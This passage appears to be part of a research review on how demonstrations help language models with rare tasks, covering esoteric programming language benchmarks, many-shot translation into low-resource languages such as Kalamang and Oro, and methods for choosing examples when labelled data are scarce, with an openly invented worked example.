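The best Befunge-98 score was 8.8% in the few-shot test and 100% in the agent study, but the two studies differ in many ways, so the gap may not be due to tools alone.

| | Few-shot test | Agent study |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs before submitting | None | Unlimited |
| Submissions per problem | One | Up to three |
| Other programming languages | Not available | Python and others |
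| Earlier solutions | Not available | Kept in the agent's files |
| Solved examples supplied | Three | None |

The models also differ, and this difference is harder to assess because it is unclear which version of GPT-5 the first study used. The documentation changed too. A sample Shakespeare solution in the first paper includes the line "You are 72.", which the guide for the agents lists as invalid.

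Access to an interpreter can't be the whole explanation, because the first study also tested two coding agents that had it. Codex solved 11 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, and Claude Code with Opus 4.5 solved 10. A few months later, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved 64. The later instructions told agents to test each program thoroughly and to use all their submissions before moving on, which may have helped. The newer models were probably also better at building their own tools.

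Sharma and colleagues separately varied the number of test runs allowed per problem, from three to unlimited. Opus solved more problems in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98 when it could run more tests. Sonnet improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku stayed near zero in both. The choice of agent software seems to have mattered little, since Opus and GPT-5.4 solved at most two fewer problems in each language when run with different software.

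The low scores in the first study are not good evidence of missing knowledge. Agents solved the same problems with a short language guide and no solved examples, so a model can fail a one-attempt test in a language it can work in. The agents' success is still compatible with a broader version of the coverage hypothesis, since they relied heavily on Python and other languages that are very common in training data. Low coverage of a language seems to matter less when a model can translate the task into a language it knows well and check the result.

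The agent study did not compare agents with and without demonstrations, so it does not settle the claim about gains. The agents also produced their own examples, in a sense, because each working program remained available for later problems. Repeating the study with the agents' files deleted after every problem would show how much these examples contributed.

### Demonstrations in Pyth and Minipy

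More conventional examples did help in *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025), a study of four other esoteric languages: Minipy, Pyth, Rhokell and 0815. Models first wrote solutions using documentation and a few examples. The researchers checked these solutions by hand and used the correct ones as examples in later prompts. With verified solutions from the model Deepseek, accuracy in Pyth rose from 16.67% to 30.82% on the EsoEval problem set. In Minipy, accuracy on HumanEval, a standard programming test, rose from 51% to 65%.

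Both gains are about 14 points, compared with 0.25 points in EsoLang-Bench. One likely reason is that the starting scores were well above zero, so an improvement could show up. The examples were also better matched to the test. The researchers attribute the improvement to showing the model a few problems similar to the one it had to solve, whereas EsoLang-Bench used the same three simple programs for every problem in a given language.

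Pyth is a very compact language based on Python, and Minipy is presumably close to Python as well. A model may only need to learn new abbreviations for operations it already knows, which is easier than learning to calculate with Brainfuck's memory cells. The result therefore agrees with the small-model experiments, in which training on related tasks let models learn a new one from examples.

This result is weaker evidence about rare languages in general. The Pyth examples came from the same set of problems as the test, so some may have resembled the test questions. The published summary also gives figures for only two of the four languages. The baseline prompts already contained a few examples, so these gains, like those in EsoLang-Bench, measure the effect of adding more. Still, examples can clearly improve accuracy in a language with little training data.

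### Newer models and a new language

Sharma and Chopra planned to update EsoLang-Bench on 1 November 2026 by adding at least 40 private problems and possibly another language, and by retesting every model. They do not appear to have published results from this update by early December, and there seem to be no scores for models newer than GPT-5.4. The original problems and test cases have been public since spring, so a high score from a newer model could partly reflect training on them.

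Harder problems in the same languages would also be of limited use in testing the coverage hypothesis. GPT-5.4 with tools already scores near the maximum, while models without tools score near the minimum. Sharma and colleagues propose creating a new programming language and separately varying its unfamiliarity, its complexity, the length of the programs and the available tools. Experimenters who also varied the number of demonstrations could measure whether examples help less when a language is rare.

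## Translation of languages with little training text

In EsoLang-Bench, giving models three solved programs as examples hardly changed the scores, but nearly all the scores were zero. Translation is a more informative test because models have seen a great deal of it, so only the language is rare, and because a partly correct translation still earns some credit. The results mostly contradict the gain claim, since demonstrations often help most with the languages a model knows least.

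### How chrF scores a translation

Most of these studies use chrF, which compares short runs of characters in the model's translation with those in a human one. Precision, P, is the share of the model's runs that also occur in the human translation. Recall, R, is the share of the human translation's runs that the model reproduced. The score is

chrF = 100 × (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

with β usually set to 2, so that recall counts for more. Suppose the right word is "river" and the model writes "rivers". Of its four three-letter runs (riv, ive, ver, ers), three are correct, so P is 0.75. R is 1, and the score for runs of this length is 94. A test that required exact matches would give no credit. The full score uses runs of one to six characters, and a variant called chrF++ adds single words and pairs of words.

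Unrelated sentences share some letters, so even a useless translation scores above zero. Scores for different languages are also not strictly comparable, because spelling and word length vary. Comparing scores for the same language with and without demonstrations is safer.

### English into ten languages

*An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (Lu, Jhajj and colleagues, 2026) tested translation from English into ten low-resource languages. It took up to 1,000 demonstrations from a pool of 1,012 sentence pairs and tested the models on 997 other sentences. The table gives chrF++ scores for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with randomly chosen demonstrations. The gains were calculated before rounding.

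| Language | 0 | 1 | 5 | 50 | 1,000 | Gain from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamazight | 2.6 | 27.2 | 28.7 | 31.1 | 38.2 | +35.6 |
| Oro | 13.6 | 17.7 | 23.3 | 31.6 | 42.9 | +29.3 |
| Anaang | 15.9 | 21.5 | 22.9 | 26.4 | 29.0 | +13.1 |
| Ibibio | 25.0 | 25.3 | 26.4 | 30.3 | 34.5 | +9.6 |
| Emakhuwa | 26.8 | 27.5 | 28.2 | 31.9 | 36.0 | +9.2 |
| Efik | 31.3 | 31.7 | 31.9 | 34.0 | 35.6 | +4.4 |
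| Quechua | 33.4 | 34.1 | 34.5 | 36.2 | 38.8 | +5.4 |
| Ladin | 38.9 | 39.4 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 53.9 | +15.0 |
| Sudanese Arabic | 43.9 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 46.4 | 47.5 | +3.7 |
| Mauritian Creole | 55.4 | 56.8 | 58.3 | 59.7 | 60.8 | +5.4 |

Lu and colleagues did not measure how much text in each language the model had trained on, so the zero-shot score can only roughly indicate coverage. The five languages with the lowest zero-shot scores gained about 19 points on average from 1,000 demonstrations, and the other five gained about 7. With only five demonstrations, as in an ordinary few-shot prompt, the average gains were about 9 and 2. Both results are the opposite of what the gain claim predicts. The results for GPT-4.1 were similar, with a gain of 20.2 points for Oro and 4.8 for Mauritian Creole.

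Some of the lowest-scoring languages stayed low. Anaang reached only 29.0 with 1,000 demonstrations, about half of what Mauritian Creole scored without any. But Oro started 18 points behind Efik and finished 7 points ahead.

Gains were much smaller for translation into English. The models already write fluent English, so demonstrations can only help them understand the source sentence.

### A new script and a new vocabulary

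Tamazight and Oro gained the most, but apparently for different reasons. The Tamazight test uses the Tifinagh script, but without demonstrations Gemini wrote valid Tamazight in Latin letters and so scored close to zero. One demonstration made it switch scripts, which added 24.6 points. This matches the activation account, and an instruction to use Tifinagh might have worked as well. The other four languages in the low-scoring half still gained about 15 points on average from 1,000 demonstrations.

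Oro uses Latin letters with accents. The first demonstration added only 4.1 points and the next 999 added 25.2, so Gemini seems to have been learning mainly the language's words and spelling. Oro belongs to the same branch of languages as Efik, Ibibio and Anaang, so any knowledge Gemini had of those languages may have helped.

Lu and colleagues also asked a native speaker of Oro to rate translations of one sentence from 0 to 100. The translation made with one demonstration looked like Igbo, a much more widely spoken Nigerian language, and the one made with ten resembled Oro in spelling. Both scored 0, while a third, made with 250 demonstrations, scored 60. This is only one sentence, but it suggests that much of the early rise in chrF++ came from imitating Oro's spelling, so a human judge might have found no gain with ten demonstrations.

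### Choosing demonstrations by shared words

Lu and colleagues also chose demonstrations with BM25, a standard formula from search engines. It compares the English sentence to be translated with the English side of each pair in the pool:

score = Σ idf(w) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L/L̄)), summed over the words w of the test sentence

Here f is the number of times w occurs in the candidate sentence, L is the length of that sentence and L̄ is the average length. The constants k and b limit the credit for repeated words and long sentences. The weight idf(w) is larger for rarer words. In a common version of the formula, a word found in 5 of the 1,012 sentences has a weight of 5.2, and a word found in 900 of them has a weight of 0.12. For a sentence about a pilot who was a squadron leader, BM25 would favour pairs that mention pilots or squadrons and give "the" little weight.

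| Demonstrations | Random (average chrF++) | BM25 (average chrF++) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.4 | 36.7 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 40.3 |
| 250 | 40.2 | 41.2 |
| 1,000 | 41.7 | 41.8 |

Fifty demonstrations chosen with BM25 worked as well as 250 random ones, and 250 chosen with BM25 came within half a point of 1,000 random ones. With 1,000 demonstrations, both methods use almost the whole pool, so they are bound to give similar results.

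Selecting the 50 demonstrations with BM25 added 7.2 points for Oro and 5.3 for Tamazight, but only about half a point for Sudanese Arabic and Mauritian Creole. The selected pairs probably helped because they contained words that were needed for the translation and that the model hadn't learned. If the demonstrations only indicated which language to write, it wouldn't matter which 50 were used.

Results with example translations from the Bible support this explanation. The test sentences are in the style of Wikipedia. With 1,000 example pairs chosen by BM25, Gemini scored 25.3 on Oro when the pairs came from the Bible and 43.2 when they matched the style of the test sentences. On Quechua, the Bible pairs lowered the score slightly below its zero-shot level. On Efik, however, they worked almost as well as the matched pairs.

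Lu and colleagues also compared demonstrations with fine-tuning. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, scored 19.8 on Efik with no demonstrations. Fine-tuning on all 1,012 pairs raised this to 27.3, while putting 25 selected pairs in the original model's prompt raised it to 28.4. This shows that a model can benefit from a small amount of text without training on it. It doesn't show that coverage is unimportant, because a thousand pairs are very little compared with pre-training.

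### Where more demonstrations stop helping

*Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (Salim, Carlin and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer prompts, with up to about a million tokens of material, on Javanese and Sundanese. The models were long-context versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Sentence pairs usually worked best. With English-Javanese pairs, the Llama-based model's chrF++ score for translation into Javanese rose from 35.8 to a peak of 39.9, at about 32,000 tokens.

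Most gains levelled off between roughly 16,000 and 65,000 tokens. Scores fell as prompts approached the maximum length, and in some cases the Qwen model scored no higher, or even lower, than it did with no demonstrations. Its answers also became much longer, a sign that it was no longer processing the prompt normally.

In the Bayesian theory, accuracy that levels off early at a low score suggests the model learned the task badly in pre-training. Here, difficulty with long prompts could produce the same plateau, so it is weak evidence that low pre-training coverage causes the failure. The open models in Lu's study sometimes got worse with 500 or 1,000 demonstrations. A thousand of these demonstrations probably come to less than 100,000 tokens, and Gemini was still improving at that length in most languages.

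Salim and colleagues also tried prompts with instructions and answers written entirely in Javanese. These contained no translations but still raised the Llama-based model's score by 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 for sentence pairs. Part of the benefit of demonstrations may therefore come from having more of the language in the prompt. The study has no well-covered language for comparison, so it can't directly test the claim about gains.

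### Kalamang and the grammar book

A language with almost no written text comes closer to zero coverage. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues introduced a translation test based on Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua. *Cartridges* (2025) describes the material as a grammar book, a word list and 375 sentence pairs. Tanzer's best result for translation into Kalamang was a chrF score of 45.8, while a linguist using the same kind of material scored 57.0. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro later reached 59.1 with the whole grammar in its prompt.

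Models seemed to have learned to translate Kalamang from a book describing the language, but the book also contains more than a thousand translated example sentences. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) gave the explanations and the example sentences separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash and scored its translations with chrF++. They report that Kalamang has 200 speakers and that its first grammar dates from 2022, so the model had probably seen little or none of the language.

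| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Example sentences and words only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five sentence pairs for each word to be translated | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book's text but account for most of the improvement. For translation into Kalamang, prompts with the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than prompts with only the examples, but this difference shrank to 0.7 when the examples included word-by-word glosses. Across all the prompts, scores rose with the share of the test's vocabulary that the prompt contained. That may also be why the explanations helped at all, since they mention many Kalamang words.

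Shaw and colleagues found the same ranking with GPT-4.1, a newer model. Its chrF score for translation into Kalamang was 17.4 with no material, 44.7 with the grammar, 56.7 with the sentence pairs and 58.2 with both. The last two scores differ by less than the margin of error. The models of late 2026 are much stronger than either model and may learn more from the explanations.

The more important result for the coverage hypothesis is that demonstrations worked so well in Kalamang, a language the model hardly knew. Aycock and colleagues also tested Guarani and Nepali, which probably had some coverage. Gemini's zero-shot scores for translation from English were 11.0 for Kalamang, 26.6 for Guarani and 42.5 for Nepali, as the accuracy claim predicts. But providing five sentence pairs chosen for each word added 27.9 points for Kalamang, 2.6 for Guarani and 0.7 for Nepali, which contradicts the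 gain claim.

Some of this difference may come from the tests. The Kalamang test has 100 short, easy sentences, while the tests for the other two languages have longer ones. Shaw used complex everyday sentences to test translation of Kanuri, a language with about 9.7 million speakers but little digital text. A dictionary and sentence pairs raised GPT-4.1's chrF score only from 13.6 to 19.2. A linguist with no significant prior knowledge of Kanuri scored 19.3 using the grammar and a dictionary. The small gain therefore probably reflects hard sentences and limited materials more than gaps in GPT-4.1's pre-training.

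### Languages with no familiar words

The Kalamang grammar book has been public since 2022, so newer models may have been trained on it. *RASHID* (Bafna, Shim and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by disguising ten well-known languages, including French, Turkish and Hindi, with a letter-substitution cipher. This keeps each language's grammar but makes its words unrecognisable.

GPT-5.1 received a dictionary, three sentence pairs chosen with BM25 and notes on grammar. This material improved translation into English, but translation out of English was hardly better than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. An automatic error check gave the worst possible score to 88% of the translations into English and 99% of those out of English. Word-for-word substitution raised chrF scores somewhat even when the result made no sense, so the large chrF gains in other studies may also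 overstate how useful the translations are.

This is the clearest support for the coverage hypothesis among the translation studies. But the prompts contained only three demonstrations, and the test passages were whole paragraphs. Bafna and colleagues also found that translating through a related, well-covered language made the output considerably more coherent. As in the small-model experiments, coverage of something closely related can partly make up for missing coverage of the task itself.

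*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) tested translation between invented languages using a formal grammar but no demonstrations. GPT-5 was almost perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, so models can use explicit rules, but accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew. Accuracy was also highest for languages in Latin script, lower for Cyrillic and lower still for Hebrew. Because the invented languages were all equally new, the familiarity of the script may have mattered, although some scripts may be harder for a model to process.

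### Training models to use the prompt

A model may also gain little from its prompt because it is bad at using the material in it. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) tried to improve this skill without training on the test languages. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on 11 other languages and varieties, including four kinds of Romansh, a Swiss language. Each prompt contained dictionary entries, three or five sentence pairs and, where available, passages from a grammar.

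In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training favours those that earn a higher reward. Here the model wrote several translations for each prompt, and the reward, r, was the chrF score divided by 100. Training then used each translation's advantage over the others:

A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. If four translations earn 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the best has an advantage of about 1.4 and becomes more likely, while the worst becomes less likely. For comparison, Šnajdr and colleagues fine-tuned the same models to reproduce the correct translations, using the same prompts.

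They then tested translation from English into Kalamang, Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin, none of which were in the extra training. The table shows chrF scores averaged over the five languages, with gains again calculated before rounding.

| Model | Extra training | No material | Full material | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 13.4 | 18.3 | +5.0 |
| Qwen | Fine-tuning | 13.6 | 9.2 | −4.4 |
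| Qwen | Reinforcement learning | 11.9 | 26.8 | +14.9 |
| Llama | None | 7.4 | 14.1 | +6.6 |
| Llama | Fine-tuning | 8.3 | 8.7 | +0.4 |
| Llama | Reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 23.9 | +12.4 |

Reinforcement learning about tripled the gain from the prompt for Qwen and almost doubled it for Llama, although coverage of the tested languages had not changed. This weakens the causal claim, because low coverage did not make the small gains before training unavoidable. Fine-tuning worked better on the Romansh varieties, including two that were not in the training data, but it made Qwen worse at using material about unrelated languages.

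Part of Qwen's improvement may come from learning to give its answer in the required form, since the original version was not trained to follow instructions. The study also used chrF as both the reward and the main measure, without human ratings. The improvement is easy to see, though, in one Kalamang sentence, correctly translated as "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold." With the material, the fine-tuned model wrote that Rustam wants to wash his hands, while the model trained by reinforcement learning wrote "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold."

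These gains come from all the material together, but Šnajdr and colleagues also trained and tested versions of Qwen with one part missing. Leaving out the sentence pairs lowered the score by 7.3 points for English to Kalamang, but by only 1.0 for two Romansh varieties that the model had trained on. Demonstrations therefore helped more in the language with less coverage, even when the prompt had a dictionary and a grammar. Leaving out the grammar lowered the Kalamang score by only 1.5 points, which agrees with Aycock's results.

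Adding coverage can help too. In *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026), training models on artificial sentences made from grammar books improved translation from Kalamang into English by up to 8.8 points.

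## Choosing examples when data are scarce

In translation, 50 sentence pairs chosen for shared words worked as well as 250 random ones, so careful selection can partly make up for a shortage of labelled data. This is relevant to anyone with only a few dozen labelled notes about a rare disease, or a few dozen programs in a company's private language. But selection helps only if the model can use examples of the task at all, so it makes sense to test that first.

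### Four prompts to compare

Suppose a hospital team has 40 labelled notes. The team can test the model on each note with four kinds of prompt:

- No demonstrations, only the instruction.
- Correct demonstrations, such as eight of the other notes with their labels.
- Shuffled labels, meaning the same eight notes with their labels exchanged among them.
- Mismatched demonstrations, meaning eight solved cases from a different task.

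Every note can be a test item in one prompt and a demonstration in others, as long as no prompt contains the answer to its own question.

Comparing the first two prompts measures the few-shot gain, and shuffling the labels shows how much of that gain depends on the link between question and answer. For programs and translations, shuffling works better than using random answers because it keeps the prompt's vocabulary and format the same. Mismatched demonstrations show whether any solved cases would have helped as much.

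The team should pick the demonstrations for this test at random. In *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) put the test question itself among the demonstrations with a wrong label, and accuracy fell even on tasks the models knew. So if the shuffled prompt contains a close match to the question, a low score may not mean that the model had to learn the task.

With 40 cases, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 8 points, so small differences between prompts mean little. Comparing two prompts case by case is better. An exact McNemar test does this using only the cases that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong. If adding demonstrations corrects ten wrong answers and makes two right answers wrong, the test gives p = 0.04. If it corrects nine and makes three wrong, p is 0.15.

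Zhao and colleagues also found that the effect of demonstrations depends on whether a model recognises the task. They tested eight models with up to 40 billion parameters. On tasks the models recognised, a single demonstration was much better than an instruction alone, and more demonstrations added little. On tasks they didn't recognise, the models copied the label of a demonstration that resembled the question, or tended to repeat the label of the first demonstration if none did. More demonstrations helped on these tasks mainly by making a close match more likely.

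Researchers looked inside the network to detect recognition. When a prompt paired countries with their capitals, "capital" ranked first among the words decoded from one of the middle layers. It dropped out of the top ranks when nonsense words replaced the capitals. Most users of commercial models can't inspect layers, but they can use a prompt with shuffled labels as a rough substitute.

### Three invented results

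The scores below are invented. Each column is a separate task with 40 test cases, and the numbers are correct answers.

| Prompt | Sorting notes by affected organ | Applying a clinic's own urgency codes | Writing programs in a private language |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 16 | 14 | 0 |
| Correct demonstrations | 33 | 29 | 1 |
| Shuffled labels | 31 | 15 | 0 |
| Mismatched demonstrations | 18 | 13 | 0 |

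The model can already sort notes by organ, since it does almost as well with shuffled labels as with correct ones. The original instruction probably did not specify which answers were allowed. The team should list and define the permitted answers, then repeat the test without demonstrations. If the score rises to about 33, there is little reason to label more notes as demonstrations.

The urgency codes follow a rule that the model can learn from examples. Correctly labelled demonstrations add 15 right answers, and shuffling the labels removes nearly all of that gain. Checking the labels for errors, labelling more cases and choosing demonstrations carefully are worthwhile for this task.

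The scores for the private language are too low to show anything. The team should first add easier problems to the test, give credit for each part that works, and count badly formatted answers separately. If the scores are still near zero, better documentation, tools or fine-tuning are more promising than another set of examples.

This interpretation of the scores is an inference from the experiments with altered labels. No study cited here has tested whether teams that follow the whole procedure get better results.

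### When selection can make a difference

*Similar Is Not Useful* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that many tasks may fail such a check. The study used a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. At every step, the model retrieves the four most similar frames from a pool of recorded demonstrations, along with the actions that followed them.

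On eight tasks left out of its training with demonstrations, the model succeeded in 26.2% of attempts when shown demonstrations of the right task and 0.6% when shown demonstrations of another task. On 12 tasks included in that training, showing demonstrations of another task cut success from 87.9% to 1.7%. The model therefore depended heavily on the content of its demonstrations. Since it had practised the 12 tasks, its failure on them suggests that the wrong demonstrations misled it. The experiment didn't test the model without demonstrations, so it doesn't measure few-shot gain.

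Li and colleagues then screened 73 further tasks for ones with a success rate between 25% and 85%, where the effect of choosing better or worse demonstrations would be easy to see. Only 12 qualified, while 57 fell below the range and four were above it. A low score makes improvements much harder to find, though other demonstrations might still work.

On 19 suitable tasks, they measured which demonstrations were useful. For each task, they tried 60 random sets of five from a pool of 20, and used a regression to estimate how much each demonstration contributed to success. They then tested several sets from new starting positions:

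| Five demonstrations | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated usefulness | 66.4 |
| Most similar to the scene | 55.7 |
| Random | 55.5 |
| Lowest estimated usefulness | 43.8 |

Visual similarity was no better than chance at finding the useful demonstrations within a task. The full measurement took 600 trial runs per task. A simpler search, which tried ten random sets ten times each and kept the best, took 100 runs and achieved about two thirds of the full measurement's gain over similarity. Careful selection no longer helped when each set contained ten demonstrations, half the pool.

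These results come from one trained version of one model, in simulation. Three other published versions did not respond to the right demonstrations, so the researchers couldn't repeat the selection test on them.

The same search is possible with text, but a small dataset makes it easy to mistake a lucky set of demonstrations for a good one. Suppose ten sets all have a true accuracy of 50%, and their scores on 40 cases vary independently. The highest of the ten scores will be about 62% on average. The final score should therefore come from cases that were not used to choose the set.

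Other methods reduce the computation needed to search for examples. The method in *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (Purohit, V and colleagues, 2025) needed 87% fewer model calls than the best existing methods, without losing accuracy. In *Easier to Judge than to Find*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether a set of examples would work for a particular question. Their method improved accuracy by up to 3.4% over other trained selectors, and it flags questions for which it finds no suitable set. It learns from the results of many trials on labelled questions, so a few dozen cases may be too few to train it.

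### Retrieving similar cases

Similarity retrieval chooses new demonstrations for each question, in four steps:

1. Turn every labelled case into a list of numbers. The simplest method, TF-IDF, has one number per word, which is larger if the word is frequent in that case and rare in the others. An embedding model instead produces numbers that reflect the meaning of the whole text.
2. Turn the new question into a list of the same kind.
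3. Compare the lists, often by cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖), which is highest when the two lists have the same proportions.
4. Put the most similar cases, with their answers, in the prompt.

Retrieving examples with TF-IDF works well for finding medical terms in text. Ge, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Improving few-shot named entity recognition for large language models*, tested it on five biomedical datasets with GPT-4, Llama 3 and GPT-OSS. Compared with choosing examples at random, it raised the average F1 score by 8.8 points with five examples and 6.2 points with 20. More elaborate retrieval methods were usually no better, although embeddings did well on informal Reddit posts, where people describe the same thing in many ways.

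Xi, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Leveraging large language models for rare disease named entity recognition*, used GPT-4o to find four kinds of term in descriptions of rare diseases, including signs, which a doctor can observe, and symptoms, which the patient reports. The table gives the best F1 scores for prompting and those for a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, a smaller model.

| Terms to find | No demonstrations | Few-shot | Fine-tuned |
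|---|---|---|---|
| Rare diseases | 70.2 | 77.6 | 83.7 |
| Other diseases | 31.4 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| Signs | 39.2 | 47.8 | 54.1 |
| Symptoms | 23.0 | 22.3 | 61.4 |

Demonstrations chosen for similarity beat random ones for every kind of term. Four per prompt gave most of the gain on rare diseases, and eight gave most of the gain on other diseases and signs. But these demonstrations were chosen from 729 labelled documents, far more than a small team would have.

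No number of demonstrations helped with symptoms, though fine-tuning did. Words such as "pain" and "fatigue" are not rare in pre-training data, so missing vocabulary is an unlikely cause. Without demonstrations, GPT-4o wrongly listed 182 terms as symptoms, 101 of which the annotators had marked as signs. The model seems to have had trouble with how this dataset distinguishes symptoms from signs. The test set contains only 53 symptoms, however, so the scores are uncertain.

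Similar examples can also do worse than random ones. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of prompt engineering for knowledge graph question answering*, GPT-3.5's accuracy at writing database queries was 4% lower with similar examples. One suggested explanation is that the model followed the examples too closely.

Choosing examples by similarity may have failed in the robot study because demonstrations of one task all look alike, while a similar medical text may contain the term the model needs. This explanation is an inference. A team should include random selection as a baseline.

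### Covering every part of the question

The examples most similar to a task often resemble each other and fail to show everything it requires. Suppose a model must write a program in a private language that reads a file, groups the records by customer and prints a date. The three most similar programs might all group records, but if none of them prints a date, the model has to guess the command for it.

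One remedy is to choose the demonstrations as a set, by maximising

value of set S = Σ idf(w), summed over the words w of the question that occur somewhere in S

As in the translation experiments, idf(w) is larger for rarer words. The search starts with the demonstration that covers the most valuable words, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most valuable words still missing until the prompt is full. For code, w could be a command instead of a word. A user would first have to guess which commands the answer needs, perhaps from a plan the model writes.

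The best evidence for choosing examples word by word comes from translation into Kalamang, where five sentence pairs for each word to be translated gave better results than a whole grammar book. The method could plausibly extend to private programming languages, since a model can't guess an unfamiliar command any more than an unfamiliar word, but this is an inference.

Another approach is to choose varied examples, for instance by sorting the labelled cases into groups and taking one from each. *Efficient and Effective In-context Demonstration Selection with Coreset* (2025) describes a method for images that first reduces the pool to a small, varied set and then selects from it. In one example, a misleading demonstration chosen by ordinary similarity retrieval led a model to answer "airplanes" instead of "men", and using the varied set avoided the error.

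There is weaker evidence for choosing examples by variety alone than for choosing them by textual similarity. When Li and colleagues forced their robot model to use more varied demonstrations, its success rate stayed at 72.5%. For signs of rare diseases, Xi and colleagues got slightly better results by grouping the questions and giving each group a shared set of demonstrations. This method also needs fewer labelled cases in total.

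The order of the demonstrations matters too. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, asked Llama 3 8B to sort pairs of numbers into two classes with invented names. When the demonstrations strictly alternated between the classes, the model continued the alternation, so it gave every new question the same label. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect. A random order with balanced labels avoids this problem.

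### Deciding which cases to label

A team with many unlabelled cases has to decide which ones an expert should label. *VIOLA* (2026) proposes a method for video tasks with a fixed labelling budget. It prioritises cases that resemble many others and that the model is unsure about. An expert labels those cases, and the model then uses them as demonstrations to label the rest. For a new question, the method can retrieve demonstrations from both the expert-labelled and model-labelled cases.

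A simple version would multiply typicality by uncertainty. Suppose a routine note scores 0.9 for typicality and 0.1 for uncertainty, an unusual note scores 0.05 and 0.95, and a third scores 0.6 and 0.7. Their products are about 0.09, 0.05 and 0.42, so the expert should label the third note first. The routine note would teach the model little, and the unusual one would help with few other cases.

A useful pool can be small. Ge and colleagues retrieved five demonstrations for Llama 3 70B from pools of labelled examples of different sizes. On a dataset of diseases and chemicals, the F1 score rose from 75.1 with a pool of 50 to 78.5 with a pool of 200. With 100 to 200 examples, scores across the five datasets were statistically indistinguishable from those with the full training set. On hospital notes, a pool of 200 scored higher than the full set.

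A team with no labeled cases could reasonably start by labeling a few typical ones at random, then run the four prompts and use the budget method only if correct labels turn out to matter. The random cases should stay in the test set, because a test containing only cases the model found difficult would underestimate its accuracy on ordinary ones. This plan is an inference from the studies, none of which tested it.

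The model's own labels need particular care on a rare task. If the model consistently confuses signs with symptoms, for example, its labels will repeat the mistake throughout the pool. An expert can check a random sample of the labels before the team uses them.

### Borrowing demonstrations from other tasks

When a task has no labelled examples, demonstrations from a better-covered task can sometimes help. Chatterjee, Tanwar and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models can Exploit Cross-Task In-context Learning for Data-Scarce Novel Tasks*, tested 50 pairs of source and target tasks. Each prompt described both tasks and included one solved example from the source task, chosen for its similarity to the target question. Compared with zero-shot prompting, this more than doubled the average accuracy of Llama 2 7B (a relative increase of 107%). The larger Llama 2 13B improved by 18.6%, and GPT-3.5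 by only 3.2%.

Much of the large gain probably came from the example showing the model how to answer. On multiple-choice medical questions, Llama 2 7B scored 4.2% with no example and 33.0% with a common-sense question as an example. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so without an example the model must often have failed to give a valid answer. GPT-3.5 scored 49.6% on the same questions with no example, and the best example from another task raised its score only to 50.0%.

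Borrowing examples from other tasks can also sharply reduce accuracy. An example from a task of labelling names in text cut Llama 2 7B's accuracy on financial sentences from 34.1% to 0.4%. Random examples from other tasks often left the model with no correct answers, and using more than one borrowed example did not generally help.

To get round these problems, Chatterjee and colleagues used borrowed examples only to create new demonstrations. They asked the model to label eight cases of the new task several times, each time with an example from a different source task, and kept the most common answer for each case. The eight labelled cases then served as ordinary demonstrations. This method can be used when experts are unavailable, but a majority vote can't correct an error that the model makes with most of the prompts.

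Examples from other problem sets seem less likely to harm newer and larger models. In *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used six sets of reasoning problems and prompted models on one set with examples from another. With examples chosen by embeddings, Gemma 3 27B did worse than zero-shot on only five of 25 pairings, by less than a point each time. Its largest gain was 12.3 points, on logical deduction problems with examples from a set of written proofs. The 4-billion-parameter model lost 27.6 points on one pairing with examples chosen by word matching. These problems all use common forms of reasoning, so the results may not carry over to a rare domain.

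Another robot study, *When Does Retrieval Help?* (Liu, Köster and colleagues, 2026), gives a hint about which demonstrations to borrow. It compared several ways of retrieving demonstrations for 25 simulated tasks. Similarity methods succeeded in 37% to 40% of attempts. Random retrieval still succeeded in 26%, although only about 4% of the frames it retrieved came from the right task. In one successful attempt to put milk in a basket, the model used demonstrations of putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket before switching to demonstrations of the right task.

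That 26% contrasts with the near-zero scores for mismatched demonstrations in *Similar Is Not Useful*. The difference may come from training, since each study used its own version of the robot model, or from the mix of tasks in the random prompts. Both studies found that similarity retrieval has trouble separating tasks with the same objects but different goals, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and putting it on top of the cabinet. For a rare text task, the equivalent approach would be to borrow examples from a task with the same kind of answer and the same steps, even if its subject is different. This is an inference from the robot examples and the multiple-choice results.

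### Prompting or fine-tuning

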